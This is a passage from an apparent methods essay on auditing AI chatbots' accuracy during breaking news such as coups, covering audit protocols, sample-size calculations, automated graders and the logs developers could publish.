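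Signposts are the hardest to score, because one event can show only whether a sign was observable. Suppose an assistant names signs of failure for 48 coup attempts, half of which fail. If the signs appear in 12 of the 24 failures and 3 of the 24 successes, they are four times as common in failed coups. If they appear in 12 of each, they are useless for telling failures from successes, however sensible they sounded. The people who check whether each sign appeared should not see what the assistant said it would mean.

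Before testing whether answers follow the evidence, auditors need to know how much the answers vary by chance. They can measure this by asking a few of the questions three times in the same round. If the replies are 40%, 55% and 70%, a move from 50% to 60% in the next round could easily be chance.

There is some evidence that language matters. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that ten leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. Their failure rate combines false claims with non-responses, so it doesn't show which was the main problem. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. An answer in the local language may differ for a good reason, such as a local report that the English-language press hasn't picked up, so auditors should check any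 difference against the evidence sheet.

A test for political bias can use two versions of the same question about a coup attempt. One user asks, "Have our soldiers finally got rid of the tyrant?" and another asks, "Have the traitors been stopped?" The assistant may vary its tone, but it should give both users the same odds that the president stays in office. An assistant can pass this test with odds that are wrong.

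### A protocol for an outside group

A university team, a newsroom or a charity could run the following audit without any help from the companies.

1. **Publish the rules before any event.** They should include the measures, the scoring and the times of each round, so that nobody can choose a flattering or damaging measure afterwards. The exact questions stay private, because a company that knew them could prepare the answers.

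2. **Fix what starts the audit.** For a coup, this could be two news agencies reporting that soldiers have announced a takeover. The team must then follow every event that meets the rule.

3. **Prepare 30 questions.** Twenty cover open matters, such as whether the president will be in office in seven days. They consist of five questions in four versions: neutral English, the main local language, a wording that favours the government and one that favours the soldiers. The other ten cover settled facts and include two with a false detail and two unsupported rumours.

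4. **Start within two hours.** The team asks all the questions in the public apps, then repeats them after 6, 12 and 24 hours, three days and seven days. Each question needs a new chat and an account with no saved history. It is worth testing paid versions as well as free ones. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight search tools with 1,600 queries, the paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

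5. **Save the answers and the pages they cite.** A link is not enough, because a live blog will look different an hour later. The same test found that some tools invented links. NPR also cites research in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources.

6. **Score the answers twice.** The first scoring, on the same day, uses only that round's evidence sheet, and the markers don't know which assistant wrote which answer. The EBU and BBC used a similar rule, telling journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the date the assistant gave it. The second scoring comes after the seven-day deadline and covers the odds and signposts.

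7. **Contact the companies last.** Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the responses in question. If auditors reported problems on the first day of a coup, later rounds would partly measure the companies' reaction to the audit. Once the last round is over, the companies should see the results and have time to reply. A dangerous error, such as directing people towards fighting, justifies an exception, which the auditors should record.

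### Live events and replayed snapshots

A live audit tests the whole product, including the system that decides whether to search and the pages the search engine ranks first at the time. It also captures any changes the company makes under pressure. The outcome cannot leak into the test because it is not yet known.

Nobody can repeat a live audit exactly. If a company fixes a fault afterwards, the auditors can't test the fix by asking the same questions under the same conditions. Two assistants that answer 20 minutes apart may see different reports, so the auditors should question them at the same time. The journalists writing the evidence sheet also work in a hurry and may miss a report that one of the assistants found.

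Replayed snapshots solve these problems. Every model gets the same reports, and auditors can test models on as many past events as they have archives for and write the evidence sheets without time pressure. The usual precautions against leaks and hindsight apply.

Outsiders usually can't make ChatGPT's or Gemini's own search return old pages. To replay an event, they have to use the API with a substitute search tool, which tests the model but not the app. A replay that supplied the news reports would have missed ChatGPT's denial of the raid on Caracas, because ChatGPT apparently didn't search. Archives may also lack the deleted posts and withdrawn reports that made the first hours confusing, so a replay can be easier than the original event.

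Auditors should use replays to collect enough cases and live events to check that the replays are realistic. If an assistant gives premature verdicts in 10% of replayed answers but 40% of live ones, the difference is probably due to something missing from the replays.

### How many events an audit needs

Suppose one assistant gives premature verdicts in 10% of its answers and another in 20%. The number of independent answers needed from each is

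n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, 15%. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 199 answers per assistant, or about 200.

Answers about the same event aren't independent. If a false report of the president's death is circulating, it may mislead an assistant on many questions at once. Statisticians describe this with a within-event correlation, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With m questions per event and a correlation of r, the auditor has to multiply the number of answers by

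1 + (m − 1) × r

For 20 questions per event and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The audit then needs about 955 answers from each assistant, or 48 events. The table shows the effect of asking more or fewer questions about each event.

| Open questions per event | Answers needed per assistant | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 199 |
| 5 | 358 | 72 |
| 20 | 955 | 48 |
| 100 | 4,139 | 42 |

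Asking 100 questions instead of 20 reduces the number of events needed by only six, and no number of questions can bring it below about 40. Later rounds on the same event don't reduce that number either. They show how answers change, but the comparison between assistants should use one round chosen in advance, such as the one at six hours.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot study would have to check. If it were 0.5, the audit would need 105 events. It would need fewer if both assistants were tested on the same events and tended to do badly on the same ones. Small groups can also look for larger differences, since telling a 10% rate from a 40% rate takes about eight events.

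The existing audits are smaller by this standard than they look. The EBU and BBC's 2,709 ratings all concern the same 30 questions, and the 180 answers in the NPR test come from 15 narratives. The fail rate in NewsGuard's audits fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, but switching to ten new claims could cause such a drop even if no chatbot improved. NewsGuard (2025) notes that reliable information was often scarce or late during June's breaking news.

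Auditors would need more than six years to collect 48 events if they used only coups. If they add mutinies, disputed vote counts and ceasefires, they might cover one event a week and finish in 11 months. Companies would replace their models several times in that period. Auditors can therefore use a live audit to judge how well a company's product served its users over a year, but they need replays to compare two versions of a model.

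### Human and automated graders

Asking four assistants 30 questions in each of six rounds would produce 720 answers per event, or 34,560 over 48 events. The EBU and BBC needed 271 journalists to review about 3,000 answers, and they acknowledge that their method has to change before anyone can repeat it regularly. An audit of this size would need a language model to do most of the marking.

Even a fairly good automated grader can distort the results. Suppose it flags 90% of premature verdicts but also 10% of acceptable answers. If 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are premature verdicts, the grader flags 9 of those and 9 acceptable answers. The measured rate is then 18% instead of 10%, and half of the flagged answers are acceptable. An assistant with a true rate of 20% has a measured rate of 26%, so the gap between the two assistants shrinks from ten percentage points to eight.

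If auditors know both of the grader's error rates, they can correct the average:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The first assistant's corrected rate is (18 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 10%. The correction doesn't restore the lost precision. Telling 18% from 26% takes about 420 independent answers per assistant instead of 200, so at 20 questions per event, the audit grows from 48 events to about 101. Improving the grader may take less work than following another 53 events.

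To measure these error rates, people have to mark a sample of the same answers. Overall agreement is a poor summary because if 10% of answers contain a premature verdict, a grader that approves everything agrees with the humans 90% of the time while missing every premature verdict. A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about 20 premature verdicts, so a measured catch rate of 90% would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. Auditors can get a better estimate by checking more of the answers that the grader flagged, as long as they correct for the oversampling when calculating the rates.

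Auditors should also check answers that were not flagged. In the EBU and BBC study, project teams reviewed every significant problem the journalists had reported. This kind of review removes false alarms but is less likely to find errors the journalists missed.

People also disagree about whether a sentence like "the president looks finished" is a verdict or a description. Two people should mark each answer in the human sample separately, and the auditors should publish how often the two disagreed. Writing a dozen borderline examples into the rules beforehand will prevent some of these disagreements.

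A language model may also mark a true answer as false because the event happened after its knowledge cutoff. The grader should therefore receive the date and the evidence sheet with every answer, but no later news. Auditors should avoid using a company's model to grade that company's assistant, or at least add a competitor's model as a second grader and have a person settle disagreements.

### What developers could publish

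Outsiders see only the answers, so they often can't tell a deliberate policy from a fault. If an assistant won't estimate whether a bank will fail, the company may have decided that such forecasts are dangerous, or a filter may be blocking the word "bank". Publishing the rule would settle this. The rule should state which kinds of prediction the assistant withholds, how confident it must be to give a verdict, and when it must search. NPR notes that companies currently give little detail even about when their AI summaries appear.

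The EBU and BBC also want developers to publish test results regularly for each language and market. For unfolding events, the results should give coverage and error rates together, along with the number of separate events they are based on. A company might still choose tests that its assistant passes. Full Fact cites Microsoft AI's chief executive as saying that auditors need access to companies' systems but must not be embedded in the companies. With that access, auditors could see whether an assistant had searched before denying that an event had happened. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish its results in full, which would let others check the marking.

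Developers should also keep a log of the changes they make during a crisis. An entry for the raid on Caracas might have looked like this:

> As of 4:10 p.m. Caracas time on January 3, 2026, the assistant searches before answering any question about Venezuela's government. Some replies had denied the US raid. The change applies to all users and languages and is due for review on January 10.

Auditors could then compare answers from before and after 4:10 p.m. They could also see whether OpenAI had fixed the general fault or only its handling of one country, which nobody outside the company could tell when ChatGPT began answering correctly.

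Publishing log entries immediately might help propagandists by showing them which false claims a company was trying to block. Developers could give each entry to an independent body straight away and publish it a few weeks later. A company that keeps such a log also risks looking worse than a competitor that admits nothing, so regulators or large customers have good reason to ask all developers for one.
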